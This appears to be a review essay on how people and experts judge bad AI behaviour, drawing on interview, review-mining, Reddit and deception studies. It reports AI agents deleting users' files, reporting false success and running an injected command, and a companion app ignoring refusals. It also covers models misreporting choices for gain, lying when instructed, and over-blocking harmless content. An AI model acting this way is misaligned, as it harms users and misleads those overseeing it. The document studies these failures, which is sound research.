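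In the **betrayal** scenario, the chatbot uses a user's long chat history to give them a satisfying answer, then reveals that it also uses that history to improve itself and make money. No participant described this as disloyal. Those who objected talked about consent and privacy, and those who approved said that the AI was doing its job. Of the 15 with mixed views, ten apparently weighed something good, such as better answers or the AI's openness, against the lack of consent, while five said that the user should have known. So although only six people (21%) called the behaviour bad overall, about 16 objected to some part of it, and a company would be wrong to treat the lower figure as permission to use people's conversations.

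**Dishonesty.** The planned trip to Hawaii includes a hotel inside a volcano, rainbow-coloured sand and flying dogs that bring gifts to visitors whose smell they like. Eleven people described this as error or absurdity. Five of them also used the language of lying or misleading, so they did not treat error and deception as strict alternatives. Wilson and colleagues found something similar when people explained their judgments of AI systems and humans. People more often saw the AI as programmed, and so as not intending the outcome. Four of Banks's participants praised the chatbot for being creative and helpful because they hadn't noticed that the details were false. People are likely to miss false details more often when they are plausible, such as a hotel that closed last year. The 54% who called the behaviour bad may have been reacting to obvious nonsense, which may not show how people would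 judge a believable error after discovering it.

### Faulting the user and the programmer

Participants blamed people as well as the AI in all seven conversations. They most often blamed the user, who they thought should know what an AI can and can't do and could simply leave. Many asked why the person in the conversation hadn't shut the program down or tried another model. More experienced users often said the instructions had been poor. Others blamed programmers, reasoning that whatever an AI does must come from the people who made it. People who did not use language models also assigned blame in these ways. Banks gives no counts for such remarks, so it is unclear how common each was. The firmest figure is still the 17 participants who brought up human misuse in the second phase.

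Banks reports that many mixed verdicts came from people who thought the AI had behaved badly but that the user had been negligent or foolish. One of them found the rigged coin toss more funny than bad, because the user kept playing. The number of people who thought the AI behaved badly is therefore probably higher than the number in the "bad" column, at least for conversations with many mixed verdicts.

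Participants blamed users and programmers less for the degradation conversation than for any other. This is a little surprising, because absurd writing advice seems like an obvious reason to blame whoever built the system. Perhaps participants saw little that the user could have done differently, since the request was ordinary and the user hadn't made a foolish bet or trusted the system too much before the bad answer.

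### The proposed framework

Banks builds a tentative framework from all these answers. It arranges the seven violations along a line and places particular behaviours above or below it, depending on whether they wrong humans or reality. Some behaviours come readily to mind even when the question is abstract. Those that wrong humans are domination, taking over people's choices, and injury, and they sit towards one end of the line. Those that wrong reality include hallucination, deception, bias and nonsense, and they sit towards the opposite end.

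Two kinds of behaviour appear across most of the framework. Non-performance means giving poor answers, avoiding or refusing a task, or doing something other than what the user asked. Discordance means causing friction by breaking social norms, for example by being rude, pushy or insincere. Banks suggests that people may judge AI behaviour as bad in a given situation based on these two together. On this view, people expect an AI to be a tool that does what they ask and is reasonably pleasant.

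Banks explains why the two should go together using sociomorphing, an idea from the philosopher Johanna Seibt and colleagues. It means perceiving real social capacities in something that isn't human, without mistaking it for a human. For example, when a dog lowers its front legs and wags its tail, its owner can see that it is inviting play without thinking of it as a person. Banks proposes that people may perceive an AI in a similar way and hold it to standards of its own. Most colleagues expect a human assistant to have bad days, slack off and make mistakes, but participants seemed to make no such allowance for an AI.

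That may be right, but none of the participants judged a human assistant who behaved the same way. Most people would surely object to a secretary who called them a flop when they asked for encouragement, or who disabled their computer for two days. Without that comparison, the interviews can't show that people hold AI to a stricter or different standard. Banks's later experiments come closer to addressing that question.

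### Did the scenarios produce the pattern?

Banks criticises earlier research for deciding in advance what counts as bad behaviour by an AI, but the seven conversations also follow a scheme that experts drew up in advance, moral foundations theory. A scene in which an AI locks a worker out of a computer, for example, was likely to draw complaints of domination. The finding that complaints mostly matched the intended violations is therefore weaker evidence about how people sort bad behaviour than it first appears. The mismatches are more informative because they occurred despite the design. Participants saw betrayal as a matter of consent, and much of the intended harm or degradation as a failure to do the job.

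Non-performance is central to the framework, but it may be a theme in nearly all the conversations because nearly all the scripts include that failure. In the harm, unfairness, degradation and oppression conversations, the user asks for something and does not get it. For example, the Hawaii itinerary is useless as a plan, and the military analysis reaches the commander's superiors before the commander has agreed to anything. The AI fully satisfies the request only in the betrayal conversation, which is also the only one for which Banks reports no theme of non-performance and the one that the fewest people called bad.

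Non-performance is a real complaint, but the interviews do not show that it underlies most of the others. People complained about poor performance before they saw any script. They mentioned bad writing when describing their own use, unhelpful answers when giving their general opinion, and unreliability when asked directly about badness. But failing to deliver does not by itself explain the verdicts. In the coin-toss conversation, only four people complained of non-performance, yet 20 called the behaviour bad, mostly because they thought the AI was cheating or hiding something. In the Hawaii conversation, only 15 called the behaviour bad, even though the plan was worthless.

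The case for discordance is weaker. Most of the scripts contain rude or domineering lines. The chatbot tells the commander that his approval is "inconsequential", warns the worker to conform, and teases the gambler who suspects it of cheating. Participants complained of aggression, disrespect and sassiness after seeing the scripts, but none of the earlier themes was about rudeness. The nearest complaints were that AI is needy, that it gives directives, and that it might offer a cold or generic reply to someone who needs support. These are social complaints of a sort, but they concern an assistant that is too eager or too bland rather than one that insults people.

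The betrayal conversation alone cannot settle the matter, because it differs from the others in several ways. The AI is open about what it is doing, and many people are used to companies profiting from their data. A fairer test would vary one thing at a time. For example, a traveller could ask a chatbot for the time of the last train, and the chatbot could either give the right time or fail to answer, either politely or with an insult. Discordance would matter in its own right if people condemned the insult even when the answer was right, and so would non-performance if they condemned the polite failure. None of Banks's conversations combines a satisfactory answer with an insult, or a failure with politeness throughout.

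### Why concrete questions drew more complaints

Banks also examined whether people describe bad AI behaviour differently when they think more abstractly. Complaints became more frequent and more varied as the questions became more concrete, which Banks interprets through construal level theory. But the first questions did not mention bad behaviour, the later ones asked about it directly, and the last ones showed it happening. Whatever the level of abstraction, people will name fewer faults when nobody has asked about them than when they have just watched a chatbot insult someone.

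Everyone in Banks's study went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of concreteness can't be separated from the effects of direct questioning and of having already talked about AI for some time. An interviewer could have isolated the effect of concreteness by, for example, asking half the participants what is bad about AI that insults people, and the other half what is bad about one particular insult.

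Findings on ordinary moral judgment conflict, so they offer no clear prediction for Banks to confirm. The paper cites the finding that people judge distant wrongs more severely. But when Gong and Medin (2012) changed how abstractly people were thinking, in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, they found the reverse, with more extreme judgments from people thinking concretely. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports another test, with 48 Serbian students. Half explained how they could stay healthy, which encourages concrete thinking, and half explained why they should, which encourages abstract thinking. All then rated four wrongs, including a student cheating in an exam, on a scale from −5 (extremely unacceptable) to 5. The average was −1.72 after concrete thinking and −0.83 after abstract thinking. When the researchers added data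 from two other laboratories, for a total of 163 people, the difference was smaller but in the same direction (−3.03 against −2.35).

The interviews look more like this second pattern, since concrete cases brought out more objections. The resemblance is loose, though, because Banks counted complaints and did not measure their severity. Calderon and colleagues cast doubt on the theory, but the practical lesson does not depend on it. A survey that asks only general questions will record some complaints that scenarios miss, such as invasiveness and energy use, but it will miss many objections that people would readily make to a particular act. Banks found both kinds of omission among the same 28 people.

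Invasiveness shows how this can distort a framework. It was one of the two main complaints people had about AI they used themselves. For example, one assistant kept interrupting an educator at work. But no scenario was about invasiveness. The final diagram includes AI that dominates people and AI that talks nonsense, but it doesn't show invasiveness separately. Banks discusses it only as a possible example of a social expectation that researchers have yet to name.

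### Who took part, and what they saw

The sample leans liberal, because conservatives were less likely to answer the screening survey or accept an interview. This matters more for some violations than others, since research on moral foundations has generally found that conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity. A more balanced sample might have included people who saw the use of a chat history as disloyal, or who thought worse of an AI that bypasses a chain of command. Or it might have made no difference, because participants may have thought that a chatbot owes nobody loyalty. Banks leaves open whether people believe an AI can betray them.

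Twenty-eight volunteers can reveal kinds of complaint that an expert list might lack, but they can't show how common those complaints are in the population. Each person accounts for about 3.6 percentage points, so oppression (75%) and unfairness (71%) differ by one participant. Degradation and betrayal differ by 19 people, which is much harder to attribute to chance, though the gap may still depend on how Banks wrote the two conversations.

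Some of the single analyst's groupings are also debatable. For instance, the analyst put "not giving what is requested" under belligerence in the degradation conversation, but it would fit equally well under non-performance, and moving it would change the ranking by mentions. Banks's online supplement includes the anonymised data, the full scenarios and a record of the coding, so other researchers could regroup the remarks and see whether they find the same two themes.

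The conversations are dated. Banks wrote them together with ChatGPT 3.5, a version from 2022, so that the chatbot's lines would resemble what an AI would really produce. Several participants still did not find the conversations believable. Some thought somebody must have hacked the system for it to advise embracing chaos. Others contrasted the defiant military AI with the flattering chatbots they knew.

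The objections to the military AI were partly about realism, because some participants had never encountered an AI that acted on its own. A designer, commenting on the worker locked out of a computer, compared AI to a bag of documents that can pull things from inside itself but can't reach out and grab other things. AI agents now do take actions of this kind, and some users have reported actions they never authorised. Participants who had experienced this might have found the scene easier to imagine, and perhaps would have had more to say about what was wrong with it.

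## What do people report from experience, and do expert lists cover it?

Most of the complaints Banks collected were about conversations that never took place. Other researchers have asked people what an AI system actually did, or have looked for accounts of it in reviews and posts that people wrote without being asked.

### Before chatbots were common

In May 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, complaints about AI were mostly about devices in the home. *Exposed by AIs! People Personally Witness Artificial Intelligence Exposing Personal Information* (Shank and Gott, 2020) asked people to describe a moral wrong by an AI that they had witnessed. Respondents chose one of six prompts, each based on violating a different moral foundation, and answered in their own words. The prompts asked either about an incident with a victim or about an AI that seemed to act immorally.

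The most common complaint, in 31% of reports, was that an AI had exposed someone's personal information to colleagues, to people close to them, or online. Sometimes this happened because devices shared information with one another, and sometimes because other people were near an audio device. For example, a kitchen speaker might read out a message about a surprise party in front of the person it is for. In another 20% of reports, an AI had exposed people, often children, to nudity, pornography, violence or swearing. Shank and Gott suggest that people reported these two wrongs so often because they happen often on personal and home devices. They argue that research on AI ethics should pay attention to these everyday events as well as to dramatic dilemmas, such as whom a self-driving car should sacrifice.

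Maninger and Shank (2022) report in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* that respondents chose each of the six foundations at least some of the time, including betrayal, which none of Banks's participants saw in the conversation meant to illustrate it. But a person who picks a prompt about betrayal has accepted that description before telling the story, so the choice is weak evidence that people think of AI as disloyal. The prompts also asked only for moral wrongs. Someone whose speaker had simply stopped working had no suitable prompt, so the survey can't show how common such faults are compared with the exposures.

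### A companion that ignored refusals

Replika is an app where users talk to an AI companion. Its maker, Luka Inc., markets it as "a companion who cares". Some users have accused it of sexual harassment, and Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied their reviews in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*.

The researchers started with 154,315 English-language reviews from Google's US app store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews, then used software to keep only those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. A language model picked out 1,040 that seemed to report harassment, meaning unwanted sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. The researchers read all 1,040 and rejected 240, leaving 800. They had chosen harassment as a category in advance, and drew categories from the reviews themselves only within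 it. Apart from a trial set of 500, they did not read the reviews the model passed over, so they probably missed some complaints.

About 40% of the 800 reviews gave too little detail to classify further. In the rest, the most common complaint was that Replika kept making sexual advances after users had said "no" or "stop" (177 reviews, or 22% of the 800). One of these users had told it about a partner. In 106 reviews, users reported that it had sent unwanted sexual pictures or pressed them for photos of themselves. In 93, it had started a flirtation and then offered a paid subscription to continue. Another 85 described controls that didn't work. To stop the advances, users voted replies down, typed commands, or set the relationship to "friend" or, in one case, "brother", but the advances continued.

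Even some people who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting complained that Replika went further than they wanted. They objected more to the lack of consent than to sexual content itself.

The Replika reviews are better evidence than Banks's scripted conversations that people condemn an AI for its social conduct, because users were complaining, unprompted, about a real product. But they seldom complained of rudeness. Professing love after six messages and ignoring a refusal are closer to the invasiveness that one of Banks's participants disliked in Copilot, though far more serious.

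Some reviewers said Replika had claimed to be watching them through their phone's camera. Namvarpour and colleagues think such claims were probably hallucinations. An engineer might therefore record as a false output what the user reported as spying. Some users concluded that Replika's staff were typing the replies. They were probably wrong about the cause, but they had good reason to object to the replies.

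Complaints peaked in December 2022, when Luka introduced erotic selfies for male avatars. They fell sharply after Italy's data protection agency barred the app from using Italians' personal data and Luka restricted its sexual features. The timing suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on product decisions. Namvarpour and colleagues also write of "widespread disapproval" of the company, but they classed only 21 of the 800 reviews as direct criticism of it. The count is somewhat higher if complaints about marketing are included.

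Harassment complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews. We can't infer from this what share of users experienced harassment, because people with a grievance are more likely to write a review, and many others probably just deleted the app.

### Twelve categories from Reddit

Rowe and colleagues wanted to quickly collect all kinds of complaints about AI. They searched Reddit, a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits, and used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, for most of the reading.

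The team first labelled 124 posts by hand to settle what counts as an AI harm, and wrote instructions for the model to label posts the same way. They tried these on a sample of posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026, and kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest proportion of posts about harm. After improving the instructions using another 310 hand-labelled posts, they had the model filter 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026, which left about 575,000.

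For each accepted post, the model wrote a summary of two or three sentences, then extracted short phrases such as "black box user experience". This produced 1.6 million phrases. The model merged phrases with similar meanings, 200 at a time, until 43,000 remained. The team then gave the model the 20,000 most common phrases in a single prompt and told it to arrange them into categories and subcategories. It produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Finally, the model used the full text of each post to assign it to every category that fitted, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

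| Category (names shortened) | Posts | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | 45% | Minor annoyances (99,458) |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 94,005 | 16% | Failure to follow instructions (32,427) |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% | Anxiety about AI and the future (40,959) |
| Technical failures | 80,345 | 14% | Bugs and crashes (37,746) |
| Platform rules and lack of redress | 77,704 | 14% | Blocking of harmless content (24,513) |
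| Privacy | 73,815 | 13% | Exposure of personal information (36,045) |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | 12% | Treatment of gig workers (34,023) |
| Financial harm | 65,094 | 11% | Job loss (24,336) |
| Faulty agents and devices | 50,670 | 9% | Smart devices and robots (23,241) |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | 8% | Deepfakes (14,929) |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | 2% | Prompts that defeat safeguards (3,493) |
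| Copyright and creative work | 9,157 | 2% | Imitation of artists' styles (5,847) |

The category names can be misleading. The largest group under hallucinations consists of complaints that an AI ignored instructions, which is non-performance and need not involve any falsehood. Invented facts account for 28,238 posts, about 5% of the total and only slightly more than the number complaining that an AI or a platform had blocked something harmless. About half the posts under psychological distress express dread about jobs or the future of society, and only 5,393 concern the gravest cases, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

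The posts about bias differ from what experts usually mean by the word. Gig workers, such as delivery drivers paid by the job, wrote roughly six times as many posts as people complaining of discrimination by race, sex or age. One driver accepted an order at 2.45pm, but the app told them to collect it by 2.43pm and then marked them as late. A driver can see that fault at once, which is seldom true of discrimination. Rowe and colleagues counted any automated decision-making algorithm as AI, so the driver's app may have run on ordinary scheduling software.

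Much of the table isn't about bad behaviour by an AI. It includes deepfakes, which people make with AI, and subscription price rises, which companies decide on. Many privacy posts describe a fear rather than an event. One person had used a chatbot as a therapist, then deleted the chats and the account, and was still "terrified" that the conversations would leak. Such posts show what people fear about AI, but not how often it happens.

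### Agents that act unasked

Complaints about agents rose steeply in early 2026, when products that can operate a user's computer, such as OpenClaw, came into wider use. In most of the 8,933 posts about runaway agents, the agent had done something consequential that the user had not approved or could not stop in time. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory, the folder that holds a user's files. In another case, a coding agent hit an error while installing software. The error message contained a malicious command, and the agent ran it while trying to fix the error, which gave a hacker access to the computer.

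Other users complained that an agent had reported success when it had failed. One was repeatedly told that a system was connected and working, then tested it and found that a central part had never existed. Rowe and colleagues conclude that people worry both about what an agent can do and about whether they can tell what it has done. Only users who discovered a failure could complain about it, so these posts don't show how many failures went unnoticed.

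The rise in complaints does not show that agents were getting worse, because complaints can rise as more people use agents, even if each agent makes fewer mistakes. The method may also have exaggerated the growth. The team selected subreddits by what people were posting in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. This could include forums for new agents, where complaints started from zero, and would probably exclude forums where people had stopped complaining by then. The reports are still useful as descriptions of what can go wrong.

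### The comparison with the MIT list

To see whether their categories resembled experts' categories, Rowe and colleagues compared them with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which its editors compiled from published lists of risks. Two researchers read the name and description of each subdomain and independently decided whether the Reddit categories covered it. They agreed on 21 of the 24 and settled the other three by discussion.

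| Coverage by the Reddit list | MIT subdomains |
|---|---|
| Full (13) | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups; loss of privacy; security weaknesses; false information; loss of a shared reality; disinformation and surveillance; fraud and manipulation; overreliance; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human work; lack of capability or robustness |
| Partial (8) | Cyberattacks and weapons; loss of human agency; competition between developers; failed governance; AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of transparency; interactions between several AI systems |
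| None (3) | Concentrated power; environmental harm; AI welfare and rights |

Some of the partial matches are weak. For "AI pursuing its own goals", the nearest Reddit subcategories were runaway agents and failures to follow instructions, but a chatbot can fail to follow an instruction, such as a request for bullet points, without pursuing a goal of its own. Under "cyberattacks and weapons", the Reddit list includes malicious software but not weapons.

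The three missing subjects appear in the posts, but too rarely to form a category. Rowe and colleagues point out that Reddit users mostly write about their own lives, and that over 70% of the posts concern harm to the person posting. Users can't easily trace a drought or a shift in political power to their own chatbot.

The team's definition of harm probably also contributed to these gaps, because it included posts about hypothetical harms only if they clearly expressed anxiety, dread or other distress. A calm argument that AI will give a few companies too much power would be left out. So the absence of concentrated power, one of the leading concerns in the survey of experts, is weak evidence that Reddit users don't care about it. The same is true of environmental harm, since some of Banks's participants brought up energy and water without seeing a list.

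The comparison so far tests only whether Reddit's complaints cover the experts' categories. The paper's appendix lists the matching Reddit categories beside each MIT subdomain, so it can also be used to check what experts have missed. Seven of the 47 Reddit subcategories match nothing there, either directly or through their parent category. These are the four kinds of user frustration, anxiety about AI, grief over the loss of an AI companion, and predatory lending with automated debt collection. Other coders might have matched some of these, for example by putting predatory lending under fraud and manipulation. Even so, user frustration, the largest category of complaint on Reddit, has no MIT counterpart in the appendix.

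Grief over losing an AI model is the clearest gap in the expert lists. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. They count 8,477 posts about it, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI initially replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. One user missed a model's "philosophical discussions" and "unintentional jokes". These users liked how the AI behaved and complained that a company took it away, so their grief arguably belongs on an expert list of harms but doesn't necessarily belong on a list of bad behaviour by AI systems.

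Rowe and colleagues also present unfair treatment of gig workers and training on people's data without consent as missing from the MIT list, but in their appendix they match both to MIT subdomains, such as worse jobs and devalued human work. They write that the MIT list treats privacy as a single category, but in the appendix they divide Reddit's four kinds of privacy complaint among three subdomains. In these cases, the Reddit complaints add detail to subjects that experts had already covered. Rowe and colleagues also compared the complaints only with the 24 subdomains, not with the individual risks beneath them, some of which may be just as specific.

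The detail is still valuable. One user keeps a dated record of their privacy settings because app updates keep reversing them. A developer could act on that complaint at once, but could do little with the words "loss of privacy".

Neither list has a category for a chatbot's unwanted sexual advances, although the forums the team started from included two for Replika users. The closest match is probably the MIT subdomain for toxic content, but its name fits a single obscene message better than a chatbot that continues after the user refuses.

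### How far to trust the categories

Rowe and colleagues checked the filter on 100 posts, 50 that the model accepted and 50 that it rejected. Only 70% of the accepted posts described an AI harm. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't describe one. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 81%.

The team used a loose filter to avoid losing unusual complaints, and expected the later sorting to remove irrelevant posts. But only 4% of posts were sorted into "Other", which suggests that many irrelevant ones remain in the twelve categories. They may have inflated the user frustration category in particular, since a vague complaint about a product fits there easily.

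The filter probably also missed more relevant posts than the team's results suggest. The team reports that it caught 97% of the relevant posts in the sample, but rejected posts made up only half of the sample, compared with 90% of the full data. The reported figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was relevant. At that rate, the filter would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts in the full data and caught closer to 80% of them, though an estimate based on one post is unreliable.

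The later steps were more accurate. The researchers judged 93% of the summaries they checked to be factual and 89% of the category labels to be correct. But they agreed with each other on only 72% of the labels before discussing them, so a lot of the posts could reasonably fit more than one category.

A language model named and defined the categories, so they are bottom-up in an unusual sense. One is called "Platform Governance, Moderation Overreach, and Redress Deficits", which is not how a delivery driver would describe a complaint. The definitions also give technical causes that the people posting could rarely have known. One job applicant spent nearly an hour recording answers for an automated interview, received a rejection within five minutes, and concluded that an AI had analysed their expressions and tone of voice. The subcategory for such posts attributes the problem to biased training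 data, which the applicant had no way of seeing.

Expert ideas may have entered the categories indirectly as well. The team did not give the model an existing list of harms when it built the categories. But the model worked from summaries that drew on a coding scheme, which the team had based partly on the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Gemini's training data presumably also included expert writing about AI. Some of the agreement with the MIT list may therefore come from the method rather than from what Reddit users wrote. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that people sorting the same posts by hand might have produced different categories.

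Four of the five authors work for Google, and Rowe did the research there as a student. They used Google's model to decide which complaints counted, including complaints about Google's own products. Nothing in the paper suggests that this distorted the results, and the authors say they will release their prompts and data. However, the public data will contain summaries instead of the original posts, so outsiders will find it harder to check whether the model summarised the posts fairly. Repeating the analysis with another company's model would be a useful test.

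Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general public. The team left out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words, and deliberately chose subreddits with many complaints. The 45% for user frustration is thus a share of the longer complaints in those forums, not the share of the public, or even of Reddit users, who find AI frustrating.

### Is frustration a lesser complaint?

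Rowe and colleagues regard many of the posts about frustration as routine usability complaints that companies can resolve by improving their products. They think these complaints are probably a lower priority for policymakers and researchers who study new harms specific to AI.

Good arguments support this view. The largest subcategory consists of small irritations, such as wordy answers and odd formatting, which no government needs to act on. The model also often applied the frustration label alongside another one, because people who have lost money or files are usually frustrated too. The share of posts with only the frustration label would measure routine annoyance better than the full 45%.

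A user might answer that they opened the program to get something done, and that its main fault is failing to do it. Banks's participants made a similar complaint about non-performance. The category also includes more than irritations, with 77,377 posts about disrupted work and 41,891 about subscriptions and paywalls. A slow or forgetful chatbot is a nuisance to someone planning a dinner, but it could make someone else miss the deadline to appeal against losing a benefit.

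The user might also doubt that ordinary product improvement will solve the problem. A company has less reason to remove a usage limit that persuades customers to pay than to fix a crash that drives them away. Replika's users tried the voting buttons, the stop commands and the relationship settings, and some wrote public reviews when these failed. Their complaint was much more serious than odd formatting, yet the company restricted the sexual features only after hostile press coverage and the Italian regulator's order. This makes it harder to assume that a company will fix whatever its users report.

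A regulator with limited time can still reasonably put new dangers first. But that is a decision about who should deal with a complaint, and people still call routine failures bad. Experts who leave these failures off their lists for this reason will underestimate how much of the public's dissatisfaction with AI is about systems that don't do what people ask.

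## Do people and experts mean the same by lying, hallucination and flattery?

If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that only two kettles are left when the warehouse holds fifty, the customer may call it a lie and an engineer may call it a hallucination. A safety researcher may want to know whether the chatbot also understates the stock of other products, and whether this helps it sell them. All three object to the same sentence, so they may disagree only about what to call it.

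### What experts count as deception

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, lists three features that philosophers and linguists often treat as central to lying: the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener. The last two are hard to apply to machines, because experts do not agree on whether a language model believes or intends anything. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) treats intentions as a prerequisite for deception and assumes that language models have none. Its test prompts therefore included a substitute for intention, a statement that the model wanted some result it could reach only by deceiving someone.

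*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. It does not require the system to have beliefs or goals in the literal sense. Under this definition, a chatbot that gives one wrong stock figure has made an error, but a chatbot that regularly understates stock because its training rewarded sales is deceptive.

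Park and colleagues say the practical test is whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. Some of their examples fit this test badly. They count a model as deceptive when it repeats common misconceptions from the text it learned to imitate, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. A person who repeats that claim after reading it somewhere is mistaken, not deceitful. He would seem more deceitful if he made the claim only to people who seemed poorly educated, and Park and colleagues cite evidence that language models give more wrong answers of this kind to such users.

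*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) uses a definition from the study of animal behaviour that also doesn't require intent. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver acts on a false signal as if it were true and the sender benefits. For a language model, the benefit is progress towards the goal set by its instructions. The model must also have had access to the truth, from its training or from the conversation.

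Taylor and Bergen tested 18 models in simple two-player games in which each player chooses A or B. In the main game, one player scores when the choices match and the other when they differ, so each can gain by misleading the other. The model chose first and sent a message, and then the other player chose. A model that had picked A might write, "I've decided to choose B." Nobody had told the models to deceive, but all of them misreported their choice in at least some conditions. They generally did so more often when it could help them than when it could not, for example in conditions where the other player had already chosen.

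In one version of the game, every outcome scored zero. A false message in that version doesn't count as deception because the model gains nothing by it, though most people would presumably still call it a lie. Taylor and Bergen can leave intent out of their definition because they compare versions. If false messages become more common when the model benefits from them, the benefit is probably part of the reason. But showing this takes many games (they ran each condition 144 times per model), and the customer who wanted a kettle can't make that comparison from a single reply.

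Other researchers try to separate honesty from accuracy. A chatbot that has the wrong stock figure and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares how firmly a model's answer commits to a claim with how likely the model rates that claim to be true. In two model families, Qwen and GLM, commitment was higher than the model's own rating in every group of answers flagged as deceptive, and in no other group.

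A model might have given low ratings only because of the preceding conversation, so the researchers also had it rate the same questions and answers in a new conversation. When nobody had told the models to say anything false, they still rated the flagged answers at only 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the rest. This is decent evidence that the models had some means of identifying the flagged answers as doubtful. It is less clear whether a rating amounts to a belief, since it is another output of the same model.

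Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, keep "lying" for a model that knows the truth and says something false for a further purpose. Applied to the kettles, the approaches give these answers:

| Basis | The false stock figure is deceptive, or a lie, if | Intent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | the chatbot means the customer to believe something false | Yes |
| Pattern | the chatbot regularly makes false claims that serve some end other than truth | No |
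| Signal and benefit | the true figure was available, and the false one helps the chatbot follow its instructions | No |
| Reported belief | the chatbot asserts the figure but, asked separately, rates it as doubtful | No |
| Knowledge and purpose | the chatbot knows the true figure and gives a false one in order to sell | Yes |

Experts define deception in more than one way, so there is no single expert definition that the public could have got wrong. For example, a chatbot could deceive the customer under the second definition but not the first.

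### Can a machine lie?

Kneer asked 333 people in the United States about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel. Half the versions of the story made Ken an experienced employee, and half made him an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. Ken had lied in the view of 92% of those who read about the human and 92% of those who read about the robot.

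In other versions, the manager had slipped out without Ken's knowledge, so what Ken said happened to be true. Most people still called it a lie, 75% for the human and 64% for the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, roughly three quarters or more of people said Ken intended to deceive the guest.

These answers suggest that people judge lying more by what the speaker believes than by whether the statement is false. In this respect, the ordinary idea of lying is closer to the honesty measure in *Confidently Deceptive* than to Taylor and Bergen's definition, which never counts a true statement as deceptive.

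Kneer points to related work in which most people ascribed knowledge to a machine in the literal sense, even though they could choose to say that it had only "knowledge", in quotation marks. This suggests that people may not have been speaking loosely here either.

A more serious problem is that the story describes the robot's thoughts. Participants read that it believed the manager was in her office, so they did not have to decide whether a machine can believe such a thing. The experiment shows that people will call a machine a liar once they accept that it believes the opposite of what it says. They might not call a chatbot a liar if they don't credit it with beliefs.

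The way a chatbot is publicized may affect how much of a mind people think it has. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that videos presenting language models as companions changed which mental capacities viewers attributed to them, and that the result held in a follow-up with 604 people. Advertising a chatbot as a companion may therefore make customers more likely to feel lied to, though the researchers did not test this.

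### Error, lie or incompetence

Many people avoid the word "lie" when they talk about a chatbot they have used. *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the United Kingdom and the United States and interviewed 12 of them. Nine of the 12 said that ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, because it has no consciousness. One, an engineer at a robotics company, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence."

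The researchers used a much wider vocabulary. They borrowed the idea of "banal deception", in which people come to believe something false because of the setting and their own habits of trust, without any motive on the machine's part. The deceptive answers that survey respondents most often reported were over-simplified (54%) or outdated (42%). Park and colleagues would not count either as deception unless it served some other end. All respondents had said in a screening questionnaire that ChatGPT had given them deceptive responses, so these figures don't show how many users think so.

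Here the experts say "deceptive" and the users say "incompetent", the reverse of what one might expect. They differ mostly in wording. The interviewees did not excuse the false answers, and eight of the 12 were using ChatGPT less for the kind of task it got wrong. A marketing manager had asked it for the current thought leaders in her industry and got a list that mixed real people with invented ones. Most interviewees found such partly correct answers the hardest to deal with.

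Three of them guessed that ChatGPT tries to produce something that sounds right, whatever the question. This is close to Park and colleagues' description of a system that pursues something other than the truth, and to a view cited by Zhan and colleagues, that language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, someone who bullshits doesn't need to know the truth, because it makes no difference to what they say. Many users may have noticed this about chatbots.

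Experts have a practical reason for keeping errors and lies apart, which is that the remedies differ. Hallucination comes from predicting likely text, and Huan and colleagues say that no one can wholly prevent it on unfamiliar questions. Lying needs a different treatment, because a model that lies already has the right answer. They measure the two on factual questions as follows:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

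P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

The first is the chance that a model fails to give a correct answer when simply asked a question. The second is the same chance when the model has been ordered to lie or given a role that gives it a reason to, such as a salesperson who must sell by any means. The researchers therefore supply the "intent" in their instructions.

They then looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that it nearly always answered correctly when asked plainly and falsely when told to lie. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, the rate of false answers fell to about the level of ordinary error. This is good evidence that, in this model, lying on command and getting things wrong have partly separate causes.

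It is weaker evidence about lying as most people understand it. If someone says "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Sydney", the person has not been deceived. The salesperson is a better example because the customer wants the truth.

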